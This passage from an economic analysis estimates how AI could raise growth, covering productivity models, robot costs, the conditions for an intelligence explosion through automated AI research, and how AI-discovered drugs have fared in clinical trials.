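The results differ so much mainly because the assumptions multiply. The overall gain is the share of tasks AI can affect, times how widely firms use it, times how much it saves per task. If each of these is 2.7 times as large, the gain is about 20 times as large, enough to raise it from 1.6% to 32%. None of the three scenarios is a forecast, and Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for them. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures what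 people believe, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how fast firms will adopt AI.

Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in every scenario, so nearly all the extra growth comes from using AI to produce goods and services. The gain is small partly because physical tasks hold research back and partly because the period is short. If new ideas normally raise productivity by 1% a year, a gain of less than 1% over four years means that research was on average less than 25% faster. That is close to the η of 1.25 for a chemistry laboratory with current AI, but it seems low for a world in which AI does almost half of all cognitive work.

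Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound, because they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Their small research effect is therefore not a safe assumption for a ten-year estimate.

### Two simulations with faster growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment responds to AI. An imaginary planner decides each year how much to consume and how much to spend on chips, AI research and other capital. More computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Building capital quickly costs more, which slows the process.

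Growth is far faster in *GATE* than in Jones and Tonetti's results. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, under *GATE*'s default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks. For growth to exceed 30%, AI must do 50% to 70% of tasks.

Such growth would not last long if automation stopped there. With σ at 0.5, free AI labour for 30% of the work people do now would raise output by about half, even if everyone displaced moved to other work. That is equivalent to less than three years of growth at 20%. More investment would prolong the growth, but it would stay that high only if AI kept taking over tasks.

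*GATE* also leaves out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, including the effects of research in other fields. If AI doubled the speed of battery research, better batteries would add nothing to output in the model. So *GATE* can't be used to estimate how much income would rise if science sped up, and its high growth rates come from the build-up of AI itself. The planner is also a simplification because real companies don't know in advance which investments will work, although *GATE* has an optional setting for uncertainty.

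*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, does include research throughout the economy. It compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AI can replace both workers and researchers. Sytsma simulated both many times for 2025 to 2045, varying the assumptions each time.

On average across the simulations, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its GDP was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. An extra 3.8 points a year for twenty years would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large, but a few simulations with very fast growth raised the average to 3.6. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points a year, which would make Agent World's economy about 1.7 times as large after twenty years. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations.

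Sytsma found that the growth difference depended most on how many AI agents a given amount of computing power could run and on how much the economy invested in computing. The difference was especially large when AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, with Agent World growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. He assumes that companies deploy AI safely and that the transition has no major costs, so he regards the results as an upper bound on the benefits.

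The four models differ in what they allow to adjust:

| Model | Research outside AI | Investment | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Included | A fixed 20% of GDP | AI research that speeds up AI |
| Korinek and colleagues | Included, with a small effect by 2030 | Rises with the return on capital | Robots and anything after 2030 |
| *GATE* | Left out | Chosen by a planner, with costs of fast expansion | Most changes in what people buy |
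| Sytsma | Included | Varies between simulations | Costs of the transition |

None of these models is clearly right for our question. Jones and Tonetti's model has the best historical basis, but it may not capture a change from past trends. Sytsma's is closer to describing a large research speed-up, but its results depend heavily on how cheaply AI can replace researchers.

### What double-digit growth would take

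Several people in the AI industry expect growth of 10% a year or more. Dario Amodei has suggested 10% to 15%, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI's capabilities to keep advancing very quickly, but argue that GDP will respond with long and unpredictable delays. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be a big change, since an economy growing by 4.5% a year is 55% larger after ten years, compared with 22% at 2%.

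Sustained growth above 10% would require machines to do much of the physical work as well as the office work. In Jones and Tonetti's example, machines can do unlimited amounts of the cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP. If displaced workers all found equally productive jobs, the gain of almost 80% could raise growth from 2% to 10% for seven or eight years. If they found no other work, the gain of less than 20% could sustain 10% growth for only a little over two years. New investment would extend both periods, but without cheap robots the economy would still run short of people for physical tasks.

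Robots are far too expensive to solve this problem. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but that they cost less than people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will reach 10% in 40 years.

*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report (최, 2026), explains why the gap is so large. A robot can weld, for example, but a welder also moves heavy parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished work. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Robot prices have been falling by about 3% a year, and a further 20% drop would raise the share of work that robots can do more cheaply than people only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

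Higher wages also make robots more attractive to employers. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages outside cognitive work rise by 34%, which has about the same effect as a 25% fall in the price of robots. Judging by the effect of a 20% fall, the competitive share would still be only around 1%.

The 40-year estimate is much more sensitive to the speed of progress in robotics. If robot prices fall by 3% a year, they drop by about 70% in 40 years. If AI doubled the rate of decline to 6%, the same drop would take 20 years, and at 20% a year it would take between five and six. So on Anthropic's figures, cheap robots are still possible in the early 2030s, but prices would have to fall several times faster than they have so far. Robots would also have to become more capable, since each year they have become able to do only about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before.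 Even after a 70% fall in prices, people would still be cheaper for nine-tenths of job tasks.

Fast growth also needs buyers. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. The consumer market could then shrink, so companies would earn less from new AI products and have less reason to develop them.

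In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If GDP without AI is 100, workers receive 59.4 with AI instead of 60. All of the additional income goes to the owners of capital, who tend to save a larger share of their income than workers do.

Even so, demand might not fall. Suppose consumers buy 70% of output at first and only 55% after automation. If GDP rises from 100 to 132, consumption still rises slightly, from 70 to 73. If GDP doubles, consumption reaches 110. Governments could also tax the owners of capital and give the money to people who would spend it. The demand problem is therefore less certain to limit growth than the cost of physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out the demand problem, so their 15% growth rate depends on the economy being able to sell everything it produces.

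## Testing whether the feedback leads to explosive growth

After a single doubling of research speed, growth eventually returns to its old rate because progress gets harder as technology advances. The outcome could be different if better technology keeps adding to research effort. Cheaper chips and better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same budget. Those researchers improve the technology further, which lets the laboratory run even more of them. Growth accelerates if the number of AI researchers rises fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research.

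### The condition and the date

Suppose a 1% improvement in technology adds κ% to research effort, so S is proportional to A^κ. (This κ is not the one in Besiroglu and colleagues' formula.) The idea production function then becomes

Ȧ/A = c · A^ε, where ε = κλ − β

and c is a constant. If κλ exceeds β, every improvement raises the growth rate. If it falls short, every improvement lowers the growth rate and the acceleration fades.

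With human researchers, κ is close to zero, because their pay rises along with research budgets as the economy gets richer. AI researchers run on machines, and a richer economy can buy more machines. If research budgets keep pace with income and the price of machines stays the same, κ is about 1. That is still far too low for explosive growth with λ = 1 and the central estimate of 3 for β, because a 1% improvement in technology would have to bring more than 3% more research.

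Even when ε is positive, explosive growth may be a long way off. If growth starts at g₀, then after t years it is

g = g₀ / (1 − ε · g₀ · t)

which becomes infinite after 1/(ε · g₀) years. The table starts from growth of 2% a year and counts growth as explosive at 20%.

| ε | Growth reaches 20% after | Technology has improved by then | Growth is infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 225 years | 100,000-fold | 250 years |
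| 0.5 | 90 years | 100-fold | 100 years |
| 1 | 45 years | 10-fold | 50 years |
| 2 | 22.5 years | 3.2-fold | 25 years |

The date depends just as much on the starting growth rate. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to AI software, with an ε of 0.39 and a starting pace that would double the software's quality every 4.5 months. The formula then gives infinite growth after 16.65 months. With the same ε, an economy with growth starting at 2% a year would take 128 years.

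Li and colleagues use these numbers only as an illustration. They also study a version in which improvements arrive at random, which makes the date random too. Even if an observer knows every parameter, the uncertainty stays large in proportion to the time remaining. In percentage terms, the observer would be as unsure of the time remaining a month before the date as a year before it.

### Delays and physical limits

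No economy can produce an infinite amount, so a model that predicts infinite growth on a certain date must stop working by then. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a model of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and it predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population growth has been slowing for decades because families have had fewer children.

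Growth could still become explosive before technology reaches a physical limit. Suppose that limit is ten times technology's present productivity. With ε = 2, growth passes 20% a year once technology has improved 3.2-fold. With ε = 0.2, growth reaches only 3.2% a year by the time technology hits the limit. Both cases meet the condition for acceleration, but growth becomes explosive only in the first.

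In Li and colleagues' model, growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite if each improvement in AI can help with research only after a fixed delay. With κλ/β at 1.39, the growth rate eventually rises by roughly 39% over each delay, so it takes about seven delays to increase tenfold. That is about seven years if new systems take a year to put to work, and about 70 years if they take ten.

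### The last tasks left to people

Aghion and colleagues worked out when automation leads to explosive growth. They distinguished growth that keeps rising but stays finite from growth that produces infinite output by a certain date.

Automating all production is enough for growth to keep rising, even if people still do the research. Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and each dollar of capital initially produces 33 cents of output a year. If TFP grows by 1% a year, output grows by 2.7% a year at first. By the time TFP has doubled, about 70 years later, output grows by 9.3% a year, because each dollar of capital now produces twice as much.

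Automating all research can make output infinite by a certain date, even if people still produce the goods. In Aghion and colleagues' model, this happens if β is below 1, but most estimates for the whole economy are around 3. AI might lower β by absorbing more of what earlier scientists discovered. But Aghion and colleagues point out that if the easy discoveries are already gone, a better researcher wouldn't change which discoveries remain.

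The outcome also depends on σ when machines do only some of the tasks. If σ is 1, growth can explode without full automation. Suppose machines do a share a of production tasks and a share b of research tasks. If output is proportional to TFP, the condition is

b / (1 − a) > β

With β = 3, machines would have to do more than two-thirds of production tasks even if they did all the research. If they did half the research, they would have to do more than five-sixths of production tasks.

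If σ is below 1, any fixed set of essential human tasks, however small, prevents an explosion. But growth can still rise if machines keep taking over tasks, because the same researchers then concentrate on fewer of them. When people do only a tenth of the tasks, each remaining task can have ten times as many people working on it. With σ = 0.5, if machines take over 2% of the remaining research tasks every year, the effect eventually equals that of 4% annual growth in the number of researchers. With β = 3, that adds 1.3 percentage points to annual TFP growth for as long as it continues. The growth rate doesn't keep rising, though, unless technology speeds up automation itself.

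### Fields that speed each other up

Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of fields linked in this way. Its condition for explosive growth combines this technological feedback with an economic one, in which higher output funds more research.

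A simplified example with two fields shows why the connections matter. Suppose that, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, a 1% improvement in either field leads to a further 0.7% improvement in the same field and 0.4% in the other. On its own, each field's feedback is below 1 and would fade. Together they add up to 1.1, so growth accelerates. (With more fields, the corresponding number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects.)

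Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation spread across tasks fast enough. This is consistent with Aghion and colleagues' result, which applies when some essential tasks stay with people permanently.

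The simulation's timeline is only six years partly because software improves far faster than the economy as a whole. It also depends on better software speeding up work elsewhere, an effect that is hard to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed the data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found little direct evidence of how much improvements in AI raise GDP.

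### Feedback inside AI research

Explosive growth is most likely to start in AI research. Once AI does all of this research, doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so κ is 1 and progress accelerates if λ/β exceeds 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, compared with about a third for the whole economy. If the ratio stayed that high and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

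Several things could get in the way. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and AI companies may run short of suitable data. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the condition changes if the supply of computing power is fixed:

| How easily research labour replaces computing power | Condition for an explosion |
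|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | (1 − w)λ > β, where w is the weight of computing power in research |
| With difficulty (σ below 1) | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

Li and colleagues' values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, pass the test in the top row. If σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of 45%, as in Greenblatt's model, (1 − w)λ is only 0.77 and progress slows. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' spending, but their results were inconclusive. There may also be limits on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, the subject of Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

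Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On their assumptions, for that to happen, each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Leading Claude models gained 16 points after February 2025, and Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded. To meet the threshold, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is too high.

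This result is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. They also expect the gain from each point to increase as AI takes over more of the research.

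*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the tasks left to people hold back the rest if only efficiency improves, and the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

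Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete to estimate progress in capability. He expressed progress in capability and in efficiency as ratios, both of which must exceed 1 for explosive growth. He estimated 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide margins of error. When he varied the assumptions at random, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. He does not treat that as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the assumptions. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of cases, and uncertainty about how fast it is improving affected the outcome more than everything else combined. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it may understate how hard an explosion is to achieve.

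### From AI research to the economy

Explosive growth in AI research need not cause explosive growth in the economy. Tadepalli's model does not include GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that people would pay for elsewhere in the economy. The feedback requires only the narrow ones. An AI could become extremely good at making code run faster, where it can test each change within minutes, without becoming any better at running a factory.

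The feedback may also stop early. Suppose an AI system relies on two algorithms that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI research can improve only one of them. Even if that algorithm came to need no computing power, the system would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that end when the easy improvements run out. The next spurt would begin when AI became able to improve the part that had been limiting progress.

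Even a superhuman AI may have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. We can use the chemistry estimates to see how much this could matter. With free AI but no automation of laboratory work, research speeds up at most 6.25-fold. If all research had this limit and AI reached it overnight, then with β = 3 and normal TFP growth of 1%, TFP would be 33% above its old path after ten years and eventually 84% above it. That would be an enormous gain by historical standards, but it is a level effect. (It also leaves out the direct use of AI to produce goods and services.)

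The limit would disappear if AI also found ways to automate the laboratory. Aghion and colleagues show that a superintelligence could cause explosive economic growth if it kept speeding up progress at physical tasks, unless those tasks had firm physical limits.

Tadepalli's capability condition gives a rough check on whether automation is spreading fast enough for explosive growth. With σ = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 3, each 1% improvement in technology must automate more than 1.5% of the remaining human research tasks. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the threshold rises to 2.1%. On their figures, machines took over about 1.4% of the remaining tasks in the whole economy for each 1% rise in TFP between 1950 and 2023. The historical pace therefore looks too slow, though not by a wide margin. Efficiency would also have to meet a separate condition.

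### A fifty-fold gain in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the growth of AI research effort as given, so its fifty-fold gain in TFP doesn't require κλ to exceed β.

Suppose AI research effort starts out equal to human effort, and technology normally improves by 1.3% a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, AI research effort would have to grow 4.7-fold every year. By the end of the decade, it would be about five million times as large as today's human effort. It has to be so large because once technology is fifty times as productive, each 1% gain takes 125,000 times as much research as it does now.

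That growth rate is less far-fetched than it sounds. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year, computing power for research would have to grow by only 57% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has recently been growing 3.3-fold a year. But tripling every year for a decade would make algorithms 59,000 times as efficient, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

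The equation also assumes, more doubtfully, that progress depends only on research effort. It counts AI researchers like human ones and has no separate terms for laboratories, materials or time. Each later row of the table changes the assumptions of the first.

| Assumptions | Improvement in technology after ten years |
|---|---|
| AI effort grows 4.7-fold a year, λ = 1, β = 3 | 50-fold |
| Duplicated work reduces λ to 0.5, with β = 1.5 | 15-fold |
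| AI effort only doubles each year | 4-fold |
| Physical work limits the speed-up to 6.25-fold | 1.5-fold |

The first two rows fit the historical data equally well. The last row is the most generous version of the physical limit, because it applies the full 6.25-fold speed-up from the first day, but even this version eliminates most of the fifty-fold gain. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether, within the decade, AI can automate experiments and other physical work or find ways to make discoveries without them.

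## Converting faster biomedical research into approved treatments

A research speed-up in biology produces new treatments only as fast as companies can test them in people.

### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to cause a disease or make it worse. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it until they have a candidate, and test the candidate in cells and animals. The company then runs three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety and finds a dose, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence.

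| Stage | People | Usual length | Drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
| Review | – | About a year | 92% |

The trial sizes and lengths are the FDA's, as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The success rates for 2014 to 2023 come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* Multiplying them gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of reaching the market, or about one in 15. That chance was 10.4% in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*.

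Even the longest trials in the table, plus the review, add up to less than eight years, but the median drug took ten years to get through clinical development in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Repeated trials and the gaps between them presumably account for much of the difference. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* says the whole process, including discovery, typically takes 10 to 15 years, and gives estimates of the average cost per approved drug from $879 million to $2.6 billion.

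### Faster drugs, more candidates or better ones

AI could shorten the time each drug takes to develop, supply more candidates, or raise the chance that a candidate works. These gains would have very different effects on the number of new treatments.

Suppose a drug takes 13 years to develop, with five in discovery and animal tests and eight in trials and review. If AI made the first five years' work instantaneous, each drug would arrive in eight years, or 1.6 times as fast. But if companies took the same number of drugs into trials each year, the same number would come out each year, just five years earlier. A ten-year estimate should count only the drugs found in the first two years, because the rest would still be in trials or review.

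More drug candidates help only if companies can afford to test them. If biology laboratories did three to four times as much research, as in the most ambitious scenario for sciences that rely heavily on physical work, they might find three to four times as many candidates. But according to Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers*, the number of drugs in development has already roughly doubled while US approvals have stayed near 50 a year. Formation Bio works on speeding up trials, so it has an interest in blaming trials. Norstella gives other reasons for the falling success rate: companies are taking on harder diseases, and they drop many drugs because a competitor has a better one.

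If the number of drugs entering Phase 1 stays the same, doubling the share that win approval doubles approvals. On a fixed budget, the gain is smaller and depends on which phase improves. Suppose it costs $10 million to take a drug through Phase 1, $30 million through Phase 2 and $150 million through Phase 3. At current success rates, each approval requires $658 million of spending on trials, including those of drugs that fail. These costs are invented, but the total is close to the $671 million that *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives for cancer trials, a figure that also includes the cost of capital.

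| Change | Approvals for the same trial budget |
|---|---|
| Discovery becomes instantaneous | 1.0 times |
| Twice as many candidates of the same quality | 1.0 times |
| Phase 1 success rises from 47% to 75% | 1.1 times |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 56% | 1.4 times |
| Companies avoid half of all failures before Phase 1 | 1.6 times |
| All trials cost half as much | 2.0 times |
| Companies avoid all failures before Phase 1 | 3.5 times |

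With a fixed budget, doubling the Phase 2 success rate raises approvals by only 38%, because twice as many drugs then need an expensive Phase 3 trial. If the budget grew to cover those trials, approvals would double. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* also finds that success rates in Phases 2 and 3 matter most for efficiency. It estimates that a company moving from the median Phase 2 success rate to the top quarter would save $383 million per approval.

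### Why prediction may matter more than speed

The history of the drug industry suggests that faster laboratory work is not enough. Between 1950 and 2010, the R&D cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation, even though laboratory tools improved enormously (Scannell and Bosley, 2016, *When Quality Beats Quantity*). Drugs are also more likely to fail in trials now than in the 1970s. Scannell and Bosley use decision theory to explain why the quality of a test can matter more than how many compounds a laboratory tests with it. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, a later interview with Lubroth, Scannell points out that about 90% of projects fail in people, although presumably nearly all of them had worked in mice and cells.

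A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose one compound in twenty would work in people. A laboratory tests a number of compounds and takes the one with the best score into trials. The table shows the chance that this compound works, for different correlations between the laboratory score and how well a compound does in people. (It assumes that both follow a bell curve.)

| Correlation with results in people | Best of 100 compounds | Best of 1,000 compounds |
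|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 49% |

Raising the correlation between test results and outcomes in people from 0.4 to 0.5 helps almost as much as testing ten times as many compounds. If the correlation is zero, testing more compounds does not help.

An AI that screens a million compounds overnight could be worth less than one that makes a slightly better guess about which of ten would help patients. The better guess is harder to provide. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that the biotech writer Derek Lowe doubts anyone knows how to clean up the existing data on cells well enough to train AI on it. New measurements in people may be necessary, and AI can't produce those by reading the literature.

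### How drugs found with AI have done in trials

The best-known count of results comes from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, which covered 75 drugs that AI-focused companies had taken into trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with a Phase 1 result succeeded, as did four of the ten with a Phase 2 result. The 87% success rate in Phase 1 is well above the industry average, but the 40% rate in Phase 2 looks ordinary.

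These rates are consistent with AI having become good at designing molecules but not at choosing targets. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains. A well-designed molecule will still fail in Phase 2 if its target has little to do with the disease.

Ten drugs are too few to settle the matter, though. With four successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true Phase 2 success rate runs from 12% to 74%. A 40% rate would be a large improvement on Norstella's 28% for the whole industry, but ten drugs with the industry's average success rate would have four or more successes about 30% of the time.

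A newer count had similar results. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled drugs at small companies over the latest three years, far above the rate for other drugs at similar companies. Phase 2 success was about the same for both groups. The sample is fairly small because the researchers included only companies they had confirmed used AI. Most of these companies used AI to design molecules for known targets.

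The equal Phase 2 rates are encouraging, because a larger share of drugs would have failed in Phase 2 if AI had only helped weak drugs through Phase 1. At Norstella's rates for the later stages, raising Phase 1 success from 47% to 75% would produce 60% more approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials. However, companies would have to pay for 60% more Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, so approvals on a fixed budget would rise by only about 10%.

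AI may not deserve all the credit for the Phase 1 results. Bender and colleagues note that most AI projects work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A 75% success rate would also have been normal across the industry in 2006 to 2008. To separate the effect of AI from that of project choice, one would need to compare drugs developed with and without AI for the same targets.

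Some AI-found drugs have failed. Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). *AI in Drug Discovery* describes limited benefits in trials of Recursion's REC-994. *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Fortune, 2025) reports that Recursion later shelved three drugs after a merger. Most conventional drugs fail too, so we can learn little about the success rate of AI-found drugs from a handful of failures.

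There is also one notable success in a late-stage trial. Merck and Moderna have announced that their personalised cancer treatment met its Phase 3 goals for keeping the cancer from returning. They use AI to choose which features of each patient's tumour the treatment should target. Primack and Rychlewski regard this as using AI to make decisions about individual patients rather than to develop drugs in general. That distinction matters less to an estimate of health gains than whether patients benefit.

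As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in early 2027, but AIAIAI.FYI notes that people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered or AI-designed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a better test because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and shortens life. It blocks TNIK, a protein that helps activate the cells that form scar tissue.

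In an early Phase 2 trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare side effects including liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

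The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that progresses over years. The trial also did not test whether patients live longer.

Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial should enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks. Enrolling the patients, treating the last of them for a year, analysing the results and getting through regulatory review will probably take three to four years, even if things go well. AI cannot shorten the 52 weeks of treatment, but faster enrolment and analysis could save some of the remaining time.

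By industry averages, a drug entering Phase 3 has about a 51% chance of reaching the market (0.55 × 0.92). Rentosertib's chance may be lower because several other drugs for the disease have failed in late trials, as *AI Meets IPF* points out. If it succeeds, it will show that AI can find a target that matters in people, though one drug can't show how often AI will do so.

### A century of biology in ten years

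In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He means AI that does everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out.

Amodei's argument starts from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, that give scientists new ways to measure or change living things. He thinks there is about one such discovery a year and that together they drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make them, and many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that talent limits the rate of discovery more than experiments do, and that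 AI could raise the rate at least tenfold. He does not expect a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of earlier ones.

But a discovery must go through clinical development before it becomes a treatment. If that keeps taking ten years, a drug that enters trials on the first day of Amodei's decade will reach patients on the last, and later discoveries will reach them only after the decade ends.

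Companies would also need far more patients and money. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Launching ten times as many, at $879 million each, would cost nearly $700 billion a year. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, fears that AI will help mainly with statistics and paperwork, not with the hard work of setting up trials at hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients.

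Amodei anticipates some of these objections, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect any benefit. Sample-size calculations support this. Suppose 10% of patients with a disease die within a year. To have an 80% chance of showing that a drug reduces this to 9%, a trial needs about 27,000 patients. If the drug reduces it to 5%, fewer than 900 are enough. Trials of much better drugs would therefore need fewer patients and less money.

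He also cites the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, which took nine months to get approved, and argues that two months should have been possible. He thinks a delay of about a year per drug would be compatible with his forecast.

COVID-19 was an unusually favourable case. The virus was spreading so fast that enough people in the trials caught it within months. When a disease takes a decade to kill, even an excellent drug may need years of testing to show that it saves lives. A large benefit also doesn't make side effects easier to find. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand.

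A surrogate measure, which changes early and predicts the outcome patients care about, could shorten trials. Tumour size, for example, may predict survival. If a surrogate cut three years from the eight years of trials and review in the 13-year example, each drug would take ten years, or five if discovery were also instantaneous. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, will reduce how many rounds of human trials are needed. He considers this especially important for drugs against ageing, whose effects take decades to appear.

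A drug can improve a surrogate measure without helping patients. Researchers have to follow patients for years to find out whether a new surrogate predicts survival. For common diseases, AI could shorten that wait by searching existing medical records for good candidates.

Amodei's forecast seems plausible for discoveries but much less so for approved treatments. It requires trials to become several times faster and drugs to become much more effective at the same time. More effective drugs would help speed up trials, so the two changes are less independent than they look, but neither appears in industry-wide figures yet. Clinical development took longer in 2025 than in 2024, and Roland reports that overall success rates were unchanged.

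### Trial capacity and regulators' rules

Some of the time drugs spend in development has nothing to do with biology. According to the IQVIA Institute, the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025, and slow enrolment was an important reason trials took longer. Companies and governments can shorten both the gaps and the trials by paying for more trial sites, agreeing on standard contracts and helping hospitals find suitable patients. Insilico's chief executive told GEN that the company ran rentosertib's Phase 2 trial in China partly because enrolment there is so efficient (*Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*).

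Trial design can help too. In an adaptive trial, researchers may change the number or type of patients partway through, under rules set in advance. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* considers a case in which such designs raise Phase 3 success from 63% to between 70% and 80%, which would yield 11% to 27% more approvals from the same drugs. The higher success rates are assumed rather than measured, and larger trials would use up some of the savings.

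Regulators have begun to adapt to AI. Roland reports that the FDA has released draft guidance for companies that use AI in their submissions, and that Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer and published a plan for using AI in its own work. These changes may reduce paperwork and uncertainty, but they don't affect how many patients a company has to treat or how long it has to follow them.

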